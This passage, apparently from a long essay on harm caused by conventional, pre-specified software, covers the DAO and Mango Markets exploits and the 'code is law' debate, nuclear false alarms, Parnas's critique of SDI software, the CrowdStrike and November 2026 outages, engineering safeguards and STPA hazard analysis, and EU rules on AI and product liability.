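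On Ethereum an investor can also be a program that runs its own instructions when it receives money. On 17 June somebody used such a program to request another withdrawal as soon as each payment arrived. The DAO had not yet reached step 3, so it looked up the balance, found it unchanged and paid again. An investor with 100 ether who repeats this 30 times receives 3,000. The bank account lost £30 for a related reason, because a second task happened to read the balance before the first had updated it. The DAO's attacker arranged the timing deliberately. Swapping steps 2 and 3 would have prevented the repeated payments, whether or not they were theft.

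The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund. An open letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed that this was a legitimate use of a feature of the code and threatened legal action against anyone who tried to reverse it. Nobody has established who wrote the letter, but its argument was serious, because the DAO's published terms stated that the code took precedence over any description of it.

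The DAO's rules prevented the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. In July, without a court ruling, most of Ethereum's users adopted a new version of the record in which the money went to a refund contract. A minority refused on principle and kept the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was an exchange, also built from smart contracts, where users could trade cryptocurrencies and borrow against what they held. In October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from it. The exchange had its own token, MNGO, and offered contracts whose value depended on the token's price.

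With round numbers, the trade worked like this. Eisenberg uses one account to sell contracts on 400 million tokens to another account of his own, at 4 cents each. He then buys MNGO on other exchanges, where so few people trade it that his purchases push the price to 44 cents. The second account has now gained

400,000,000 × $0.40 = $160 million,

and the first has lost the same amount. Mango's program treats the gain as collateral and lets the second account borrow other people's deposits against it. When the price falls back, the collateral is worth very little, and Eisenberg has no reason to repay the loan.

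The program worked correctly when it read the market price, valued the collateral and lent accordingly. This differs from the DAO, whose code had two steps in the wrong order.

### Whether the code was the agreement

Eisenberg called this a "successful and legal trading strategy". Supporters of the general argument, known as "code is law", say that everyone who puts money into a smart contract can read its rules first and accepts them by joining, so the other users have already agreed to any trade the rules allow. The argument has some force, because people choose smart contracts so that no bank or official can overrule them, and they lose that benefit if a court can reverse any result that most users dislike.

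The weakness of treating code as the final authority is that it assumes users agreed to everything a program allows. Most of Mango's users had probably never read the code, and those who had would be unlikely to have deposited money if they had noticed that it allowed this trade. The DAO's investors had gone further than most by accepting terms that put the code first, yet most Ethereum users still reversed the result. Defenders of the code can correctly reply that users are free to adopt any version of a blockchain, but that freedom means the code was never the final authority.

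Prosecutors based their case on deception and intent, arguing that Eisenberg had made the collateral look valuable when he knew it wasn't, and had borrowed without intending to repay. In 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud.

In May 2025 the judge, Arun Subramanian, vacated the first two convictions and acquitted Eisenberg of the third (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025). He vacated the first two because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place, so that part of the ruling did not address whether code is law. To justify the location, prosecutors had pointed to a contractor's staff in Manhattan, who helped detect the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie who could not withdraw tokens. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that neither was an essential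 part of what Eisenberg did.

The wire fraud acquittal comes closer to a case of harm done entirely within the program's rules. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge found no evidence that Mango required borrowers to promise repayment. Mango had no terms of service, only a button marked "borrow". Eisenberg also hadn't lied about his collateral, because the program measured the collateral's value itself.

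The prosecutors appealed, and in a brief filed in December 2025 they argued that "borrow" ordinarily means intending to repay, and that Mango's user guide set out what borrowers had to do. They compared Mango's program with the software banks use to approve loans. The comparison is good up to a point, since a person who lies on an online loan form commits fraud even if no human reads it. But Eisenberg entered no false statement, and people had really traded at that price, although he was the reason it was so high. The appeal appears to be undecided still.

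Even the 2025 ruling only partly supports "code is law." WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge considered what Mango's code allowed when assessing Eisenberg's actions on Mango, but not when assessing his purchases on other exchanges. The judge assessed those purchases by their effect on the wider market.

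### Instructions and purposes

The second premise of the safety argument is that nobody coded a harmful behaviour. This is true of Robodebt's averaging if it refers only to the instructions. Given a yearly income of A$26,000, Robodebt would divide it by 26 to get A$1,000, and a household budgeting program might do the same calculation to help somebody plan her spending. Robodebt used the result to demand money, but nobody could tell that from reading the division.

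Even if the policy caused the harm in these cases, the software spread it faster than officials averaging incomes by hand could have. Before Robodebt, the department checked about 20,000 people a year for overpayments, and by late 2016 it was starting about that many checks a week. An official who works through one case at a time also has a chance to notice that the woman had lost her job, but Michigan's results suggest that this is a weak safeguard when the official has to follow the same rule as the computer.

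Designers could give a program more information about its purpose, but the program would have to rely on what people told it. The department would have described Robodebt as a way to recover overpayments, and a thief could claim to be an honest borrower. Mango's designers could not simply have forbidden people to trade with themselves, because the program had no way to detect that one man controlled both accounts. They could have limited how much anyone could borrow against a token that few people traded, and that rule would have worked without any information about Eisenberg's identity or intentions.

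## How large can the harm be?

Robodebt took money from 381,000 people using a division that a schoolchild could do, so a program doesn't need intelligence to do widespread harm. The size of the harm depends more on what the program is connected to, how many systems share it, and how soon people can stop it. As a rough guide, the harm from a fault is

N × d × t,

where N is the number of systems that share the fault, d is the damage each one does in an hour, and t is the number of hours before people stop it.

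Even a simple program can cause great harm if many devices run it. Suppose a fault makes a thermostat switch on a 2-kilowatt heater at midnight. In one house, this wastes a little electricity. If a million thermostats have the same fault, they add 2 million kilowatts of demand at once, about the output of two nuclear reactors, and could cause a blackout. The total harm would then be more than a million times the harm in one house, because a blackout also affects people who don't own the thermostat.

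### False nuclear warnings

Nothing can do more harm than nuclear weapons, and computers have several times reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. In the late 1970s, American satellites and radars watched for Soviet missiles and sent their data to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado. NORAD's computers sent their analysis to three other command posts, including the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. The satellites and some of the radars also sent their data directly to those three posts.

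On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that the alarm ended when officials looked at the raw satellite data, which showed no launches.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. This corrects newspaper reports that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that nobody could reproduce the failure and that human error, computer error or both could have caused it.

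The alarms of 1980 began with a message that NORAD sent constantly to check its lines to the other command posts. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros as the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip began to fail in the computer that prepared these messages and randomly turned some of the zeros into 2s, so 000 could become 002 or 200.

At about 02:25 Washington time on 3 June, SAC's screen falsely showed two missiles from submarines, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later. Within about two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD's screens, which received their data by another route, showed no missiles. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defence secretary to President Carter, reports that SAC's screen next showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles from submarines,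 then 220 land-based missiles that had already landed.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report on an investigation by two senators, explains why the duty officers concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called more senior people into a conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The Strategic Air Command ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display, slightly longer than the 30 minutes or so that a land-based missile takes to arrive.

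Three days later it happened again, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The software NORAD had added to catch the error didn't work, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. The chip may not be the whole explanation. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that two of the false displays showed 6 and 9,000 missiles, which can't come from changing zeros to 2s.

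Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the Sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that sunlight reflected strongly off high clouds. The system's software counted the reflections as launches. The Mars Polar Lander's software similarly registered a jolt as a landing.

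The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also doubted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual.

| Alarm | Hardware | Software | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | No known fault | A simulated attack reached the live display | NORAD ran tests on its working system; an operator may also have made a mistake |
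| June 1980 | A failing chip | Line checks looked like attack warnings, and no program checked them before they went out | Officers prolonged the alert after deciding it was false |
| September 1983 | No known fault | The program counted sunlit clouds as launches | The designers had apparently not allowed for the reflection |

### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly recognized the machines' errors. The records give this conclusion some support. In the 18 months ending that June, the command posts held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. Officers called only four conferences at the next level up and none at the highest level, which would have included the president.

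But these false warnings were easy to recognise because they did not match the sensor data. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as a training exercise, and one at first looked as if it might reach the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have detected real missiles in the air. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, warns that a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis could have ended worse.

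The alerts might also have alarmed the Soviets. When journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers could see an American alert on their warning systems and respond with their own, setting off a chain reaction, an official would not rule it out.

Petrov's role is easy to exaggerate. He made a good decision under great pressure, but at least three levels of command were above him, and Soviet forces would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before retaliating.

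People can also lose the evidence they need to recognize a false alarm, even if the warning program stays the same. In January 1995, Russian radars mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for an American submarine missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Russia's satellites could at least show that no missiles had been launched from the American missile fields. By 2000 most of those satellites had failed or were drifting out of control, so Forden and colleagues warned that Russia's leaders would have far less information if the same alarm happened again.

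### Parnas and the untestable program

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which would use satellites to detect Soviet missiles and destroy them in flight. David Parnas, a leading software engineer, joined a panel on its computing but resigned in June 1985. He had worked on military software for years and did not object to weapons research as such. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust its software.

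The programmers of a missile defense system would have to write rules for telling warheads from decoys, although the enemy would design the decoys to defeat those rules. In battle, the system would lose satellites and computers unpredictably, so it would have to work in arrangements nobody had tried. Only a nuclear war could test it under realistic conditions. Military software usually becomes reliable because people use and repair it. Parnas noted that the US Navy sometimes flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, but a missile attack would be over before anybody could find a bug.

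Testing would set no upper limit on SDI's failure rate under the rule of 3/n, because n, the hours of realistic use, would be zero. Parnas didn't expect proof to help either, because nobody could write a specification that reliably described the attack. Proofs have become much easier to produce, but programmers still can't use them to find out what an enemy's decoys will look like.

The Eastport Study Group, which advised SDI's managers, replied in December 1985 that the software was feasible if the satellites worked largely independently. The group argued that engineers could then test a few satellites and estimate how the whole system would perform. Parnas answered that nobody could test even one satellite's software against a real attack, and that the satellites might not fail independently. The UK's air traffic backup failed along with the main system, which supports his second point.

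### Bundy's limit

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, also opposed SDI. Its weapons would have to fire within seconds, leaving no time for a person to check whether an alarm was real. He thought the most likely result was that a false alarm would start the war SDI was supposed to prevent.

Bundy later wrote more generally about what he calls dumb machines, which are very good at one narrow task and useless at everything else. People who see a computer win at chess or Go tend to assume that it is clever in other ways too. They may then rely on it where it doesn't work, as when a medical program recommends the wrong treatment for a disease it doesn't cover. Bundy argues that such mistakes threaten individuals but not humanity, unless people allow a dumb machine to unleash weapons of mass destruction.

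The Soviet Union came fairly close to that exception with Perimeter, a system it developed in the 1980s in case an American strike killed its leaders. If Perimeter lost contact with them and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles, but the system did not launch those rockets on its own.

Bundy is probably right about the weapons, but a dumb program can also cause harm on a scale between individuals and humanity. It threatens individuals when it is wrong about one patient at a time, but can disrupt a country in an afternoon if millions of computers run it.

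### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. The Dispatch reports that the failure disrupted hospitals, emergency services, courts and banks, and that airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights a day for three days.

CrowdStrike traced the crash to a rule in the update that used 21 pieces of information, when the software on each computer supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it read past the end of a list in memory. Earlier rules had accepted any value for that item, so the mismatch had done no harm until then. Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, so its error crashed the whole machine.

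CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which made t short for machines that had not yet received it. Many that had received it crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected less than 1% of Windows machines. The damage was large mainly because so many of the affected machines belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

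Some critics blamed the concentration of the software industry in a few companies. Suppose one supplier serves every hospital in a country and has a 5% chance each year of sending out a bad update. If ten suppliers, each with a 5% chance, shared the hospitals equally, the average number of hospitals hit each year would be the same, but failures would be about ten times as frequent and a tenth as large. That would be an improvement, because a hospital whose computers are down can send patients to one whose computers still work. But small suppliers may be more careless. Yameen Huq of the Aspen Institute told The Dispatch that more people examine a large company's software, though any mistake they miss spreads further.

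### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed worldwide from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day. Microsoft blamed a defect in its gateway servers, which handle connections to the service. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, a fix introduced the defect in July, and it caused no trouble for over three months.

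The defect involved a lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared value. Programmers usually use locks to prevent race conditions like the one in the bank account, but a server can stop responding if too many tasks wait for the same lock. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had tested mostly on weaker ones.

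About 15 hours before the failure, a routine switch moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings service, onto the same gateway. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already offline for an unrelated reason. When a fraction q of the servers is out, each of the others has to carry

1/(1 − q)

times its usual load. At 14% this is an extra 16%, which Microsoft could have managed without the Teams traffic. But as the extra work triggered the defect, servers failed and the system passed their work to the rest. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that over 80% of the servers in North America eventually stopped responding. With 80% out, each remaining server would have to carry five times its usual load.

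The American aviation failure came the next day and was unrelated to Microsoft. The contractor L3Harris was replacing an old copper line with optical fibre at a radio site in Arkansas. Bryan Bedford, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress on 1 December that a technician went ahead with a router installation without knowing that the fibre line was defective. This sent excessive traffic through a backup copper line, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

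Old equipment elsewhere in the network became unstable when it received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, a load that a modern web server would handle easily. The instability spread to 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres, and the FAA stopped departures across the country until 8:15 p.m. Eastern Time. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that, by the FAA's count, airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. Some radio and radar kept working, and about 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Bedford blamed a bad installation, while L3Harris still blames incompatible routers.

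Payments at JPMorgan Chase and services at Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also failed that week, and some officials suspected hurried patching. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were rushing to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said these patches had kept some systems from restarting, including at the NSA. Senator Mark Warner saw good reason to think the outages were unintended results of efforts to make systems safer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*.

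Hurry could plausibly explain the NSA's outage, although the agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance. It doesn't fit the two largest failures, because Microsoft released its July fix gradually over several weeks and the FAA's contractor was replacing a line that was due to be discontinued. The government says there is no sign that the outages were linked, and the official causes collected in TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* have little in common. Hurried patches may still cause more outages, since the number of published flaws has roughly doubled in a year.

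### Whether halting limits the harm

Most of the machines affected by the CrowdStrike and Microsoft failures stopped working, which fits the view that narrow software usually fails by halting. This still caused harm because people were relying on those machines. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that British hospitals cancelled some operations during the Microsoft outage, that the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals, and that one consultancy estimated worldwide losses at about $7 billion.

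In the 1980 nuclear false alarms, a component failed but the computer kept running and sent out false numbers in the correct format. If it had crashed instead, the officers would have known that a line was down, and Strategic Air Command would have had no reason to start its bombers' engines over a false report of 200 missiles. Halting is therefore usually the better way to fail when a program's output could start a war, but it is much less reassuring when a hospital needs the program to keep working.

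### What a global catastrophe would require

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break the path from a technical failure to the end of civilisation into steps and insist that each needs its own evidence. They write about advanced AI, but this approach is also useful for fixed software. A narrow program could cause a global catastrophe by setting off weapons of mass destruction, or by stopping services such as power, water and food distribution long enough to kill very many people.

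| What would have to be true | Nearest known case | Never observed |
|---|---|---|
| A program goes wrong at a bad moment | The false alarms and outages above | – |
| Its failure can kill on a global scale | Nuclear warning computers; Perimeter | A program launching nuclear weapons with no person involved |
| The failure reaches vital services in many countries at once | CrowdStrike; Microsoft | Power, water and food supplies failing together worldwide |
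| People don't stop it in time | Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unwanted trades | People launching nuclear weapons because of a false warning |
| Society cannot recover | Crashed computers that could not download their own repair | A software failure that permanently destroyed the means of repair |

The last condition is the hardest for an outage alone to meet. Hospitals went back to paper, aircraft landed, and engineers restored Microsoft's email within about a day. To cause a catastrophe, an outage would have to outlast stocks of food, fuel and medicine, and also disable the people and equipment needed to end it. A nuclear war could do that much damage without any further software failure.

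It is tempting to conclude from the clean record that an accidental nuclear launch is almost impossible. Computers and radars have been giving false nuclear warnings since at least 1960, when an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, and nobody has launched a missile in response. But 66 clean years, by the rule of 3/n, exclude only rates above

3/66 ≈ 4.5% a year,

or about one launch every 22 years. The separate sensors and layers of command are better evidence that the real risk is much lower. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* is sceptical about how much the people in those layers add, since the officers of 3 June had working sensors that showed no attack and still kept to their checklists for half an hour.

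## Which precautions work, and who is liable when they fail?

Designers can't list every situation, so the most useful precautions also work against faults nobody has thought of, as the Therac-20's protective circuits did. These precautions still rest on assumptions, but the assumptions are usually about simple things, such as a heater's power, and people can check them without reading the code.

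### Limits on authority

Suppose a room loses 50 watts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. A 1,000-watt heater that never switches off can warm the room by at most

1,000 / 50 = 20 °C

above the outdoor temperature. On a 2 °C night the room can't get hotter than 22 °C, even if the thermostat's programmer typed 91 instead of 21 or an attacker rewrote the whole program. On an 18 °C night, though, the same fault could take the room to 38 °C, and a towel on the heater can catch fire in any weather. A smaller heater would be safer on the mild night but useless on the cold one.

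Boeing faced the same conflict when it raised the limit on MCAS. A limit on a program's authority works only if the program needs less power to do its job than to do serious harm.

Designers can also limit the total effect of many small actions. Knight Capital built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or about $148 million a minute. At that rate, a separate program with a cap of $200 million would have stopped the trading after about 80 seconds. Whoever set the cap would have needed to know how much Knight could afford to risk, but nothing about Power Peg. But a tight cap may also stop a broker on an unusually busy day.

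### Independent interlocks

An interlock prevents an action unless some condition holds. For example, a heater might contain a metal strip that bends as it warms and breaks the circuit if the casing gets too hot. The strip runs no code, so bugs in the heater's software can't affect it.

Suppose the program overheats the heater once in 10,000 hours, and the strip fails to break the circuit one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the heater becomes dangerous only once in

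10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million hours.

Confirming that figure directly would take thousands of years on one machine, but testing the program for 30,000 hours and the strip 3,000 times would take only a few years. Multiplying their failure rates is much more reasonable than multiplying those of two versions of one program, though a power surge might still damage both the computer and the strip.

Interlocks also fail when staff bypass them after too many false alarms, or when nobody tests a strip that has been stuck for years. Attackers can also target an interlock that is itself a networked computer, as they did with Triton. Extra protection can introduce new faults. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes a NASA experimental aircraft that used two versions of its control system to guard against software errors. All the software problems in its flight tests came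 from the part that managed the two versions. An interlock should therefore be much simpler than the system it guards.

### Rejected inputs and safe states

A program can refuse any input outside a stated range. The thermostat might ignore readings below −20 °C or above 50 °C. Its designer doesn't need to know why a reading is wrong, but the check misses wrong readings that fall within the range, such as those from a sensor heated by the sun.

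A program still has to do something after it rejects an input. If Ariane 5's navigation units had replaced the out-of-range value with the largest number that fitted instead of shutting down, the rocket would probably have survived, because nothing in flight depended on that value. The inquiry board recommended that sensors keep sending the best data they have.

Shutting down is a good response only where a safe state exists. A lift or a train can stop. An infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a patient's vein, can usually stop giving a painkiller, but stopping a drug that keeps up blood pressure could kill the patient. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so designers have to keep it flying with fewer functions, often by handing control to the pilots. This assumes that the pilots are ready and understand what has gone wrong. Two Lion Air crews faced the same faulty sensor on a 737, and only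 the first switched off the stabiliser motor.

When a plant cannot be stopped, leaving its controls as they are is safe only if the plant is in a steady condition at that moment. Leveson gives the example of an English chemical plant whose computer was programmed to leave its controls alone and sound an alarm if anything went wrong. The computer had just added catalyst to a reactor and begun to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it left the flow low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

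### Staged release and human approval

If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to only 1% of the 8.5 million machines affected and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed and the company could have spared the rest.

Staged release assumes that a fault appears quickly and among the first machines. If it affects a fraction p of machines, the chance of seeing it at least once in the first m is

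1 − (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>.

Gradual release quickly reveals a fault that crashes every machine. A fault that affects one machine in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 10,000, though it would crash only 85 of the 8.5 million. A greater weakness is that some faults take months to appear. Microsoft's gradual release in July did not expose a defect that caused trouble only in November. Slow release also gives attackers time to study security patches before every machine has them.

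Human approval works when a person has time to think, information that doesn't come from the program, and real freedom to refuse. Petrov could check the warning against ground radars, which showed nothing unusual. In Panama, the second physicist to sign each chart had only the computer's figures. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Approval suits decisions that are rare, slow and serious. Someone who has to approve hundreds a day will probably stop reading them.

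### A hazard analysis of an infusion pump

Designers still need a way to decide which dangers to guard against. Engineers have long used fault trees, which start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that such methods suit simpler electromechanical systems, where most accidents begin with a broken part. Her alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a loss of control. The analyst asks which commands would be dangerous, and then why a person or a program might give them.

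One example is an infusion pump that delivers morphine at a steady rate and lets the patient press a button for a small extra dose. The analysis has five steps.

1. The analyst lists the losses to prevent. Here the patient might die, suffer an injury or lie in severe pain.
2. She lists the hazards that could lead to those losses. The patient might receive too much morphine, too little morphine, or air in the vein.
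3. She draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. A doctor prescribes a dose, a nurse enters it along with the drug's concentration, and the software runs the motor. Sensors report to the software, the screen informs the nurse, and the nurse watches the patient.
4. She asks how each command could be unsafe. STPA provides four possibilities.
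5. She looks for the causes of each unsafe command.

The fourth step might produce this table for the command "run the motor":

| How the command can be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The software doesn't give it when the patient needs it | The pump stays off after a change of bag | Too little morphine |
| The software gives it in the wrong conditions | The pump runs with air in the tube | Air in the vein |
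| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The pump starts before the nurse has confirmed the dose | Too much morphine |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The pump keeps running after the full dose | Too much morphine |

Each row becomes a rule for the designers, such as "the pump must not run while there is air in the tube". They can enforce that rule with a sensor without listing every way air might get in.

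For the fifth step, suppose the doctor prescribes 2 milligrams of morphine an hour. The software divides the dose by the concentration to get the flow. The screen offers the previous bag's concentration, 1 milligram per millilitre, and the nurse accepts it, so the pump delivers 2 millilitres an hour. But the pharmacy has sent a stronger bag, with 5 milligrams per millilitre, and the patient receives

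2 × 5 = 10 milligrams an hour.

The motor, sensors and software have all met their specifications, but the software has the wrong information about the bag, and nothing in the control structure would correct it. A good analyst might include this in a fault tree too, but she wouldn't find it by looking for broken parts. The designers could make the pump read a barcode on each bag. They could also add a breathing monitor, which would help catch overdoses with other causes too.

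STPA can still miss hazards that involve anything the diagram leaves out. A patient who has had too much morphine is usually too drowsy to press the button for another dose, which makes the button fairly safe. But relatives sometimes press it for a sleeping patient, meaning to help, and an analyst whose diagram shows only the patient using the button may not think of them.

### What STPA finds that older methods miss

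Leveson's *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* reports that an STPA hazard analysis of an American missile defence system found so many ways it could launch a missile by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended, and the danger came from cases missing from the software or from obscure timing. Leveson argues that fault trees and other standard techniques could not have found these scenarios.

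MIT and Japan's space agency, JAXA, also applied both methods to an unmanned cargo craft that supplies the International Space Station. Leveson lists 16 kinds of cause, including failed components, late information about the craft's position and mistaken beliefs among the crew. STPA found all 16, and the fault tree found only some of them.

The six-month delay suggests that the missile findings were serious. But both results come from the method's inventor. A list of kinds of cause also doesn't show how many separate dangers each method found, or whether the analysts were equally skilled. And a longer list doesn't prove that a system will have fewer accidents. Showing that would require following many comparable systems for years, because serious accidents are rare.

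### Foreseeable misuse and ISO 21448

Engineers and courts usually expect designers to allow for *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use they did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. The relative who presses the morphine button is an example. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives others, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration and the behaviour of children. It also says that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a label reading "patient only" might not be enough.

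ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road-vehicle hazards that arise without any malfunction, when a function works as designed but is inadequate for the situation or when someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers electronics that go wrong. ISO 21448 is mainly for systems that have to sense their surroundings, such as automatic emergency braking. For example, a car's radar could pick up a strong echo from a steel plate over some roadworks and make the car brake hard in front of a lorry, even if every part met its specification.

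ISO 21448 divides driving situations into four groups by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers redesign the system to deal with known hazards and use simulations and road tests to look for unknown ones. They can't find them all, so they also need evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low. By the rule of 3/n, that can take tens of millions of kilometres of driving without a dangerous event. The standard leaves deliberate abuse and cyberattacks to other rules.

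### Which programs the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce its outputs. An explanatory passage adds that the definition should not cover systems that carry out operations automatically using rules defined solely by people. On a plain reading, the definition excludes most pre-specified software.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) partly confirm that reading. They exclude "basic data processing", such as sorting a database or using an ordinary spreadsheet, which follows fixed, human-programmed rules without learning, reasoning or modelling. But they include programs that reason from knowledge that experts have encoded, such as early medical diagnosis systems. The Act would therefore probably cover a program like MYCIN, even though people wrote all its rules.

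The boundary is hard to follow. The guidelines list search among the techniques that can make a program AI, yet they exclude a chess program that searches for its moves and scores positions by hand-written rules. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary on an earlier version, found no obvious logic behind the examples and attributed this to contradictions in the Act's own explanation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle where the boundary lies.

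Regulation 2026/1744 amended the Act from 27 July 2026 but left the definition of an AI system unchanged, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses such as assessing claims for welfare benefits, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. Machinery will instead get equivalent requirements through the EU's machinery regulation, also by August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Even a program that counts as AI may face few requirements, since the European Commission expects the Act to place none on the vast majority of AI systems.

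### Liability for defective software

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to software whether or not it is AI. Manufacturers are liable for the damage their defective products cause, even if nobody was careless. Free and open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it in the course of business. The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier ones.

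A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so software that follows its specification exactly can still be defective. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. English criminal courts, by contrast, start by presuming that computers are reliable.

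To escape liability for a situation its designers failed to foresee, a manufacturer has to prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This may become harder as AI tools find bugs that years of testing missed. EU member states can also choose to drop this defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine countries have chosen to keep it, some with exceptions, while Finland's draft law does not include it.

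Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by their updates, or by a lack of necessary safety updates, while the software is under their control. A hacker's exploitation of a vulnerability in a product does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

Much of the harm that fixed software causes falls outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or lost data. Property and data used only for work do not qualify. Purely financial losses don't qualify either, so the airlines that CrowdStrike's update grounded could not have claimed under it.

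EU countries have to turn the directive into national law, and many are late. Germany published its law on 27 October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), which does not yet count Germany, lists Hungary and Croatia as finished, 12 countries as under way, and 13, including France and Spain, as having reported no significant progress. Freeman and colleagues count Lithuania as finished too. Ireland's government has indicated that it will meet the deadline, but it had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). People generally can't enforce a directive itself against a company, so in a country that is late, an injured person would probably have to sue under the old law, which is less clear about software.

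The UK has not adopted the directive, though Northern Ireland has to implement it. In October 2026 the Law Commission proposed that UK law treat software as a product too, but its consultation runs until January 2027.

### Fixed programs outside the AI Act

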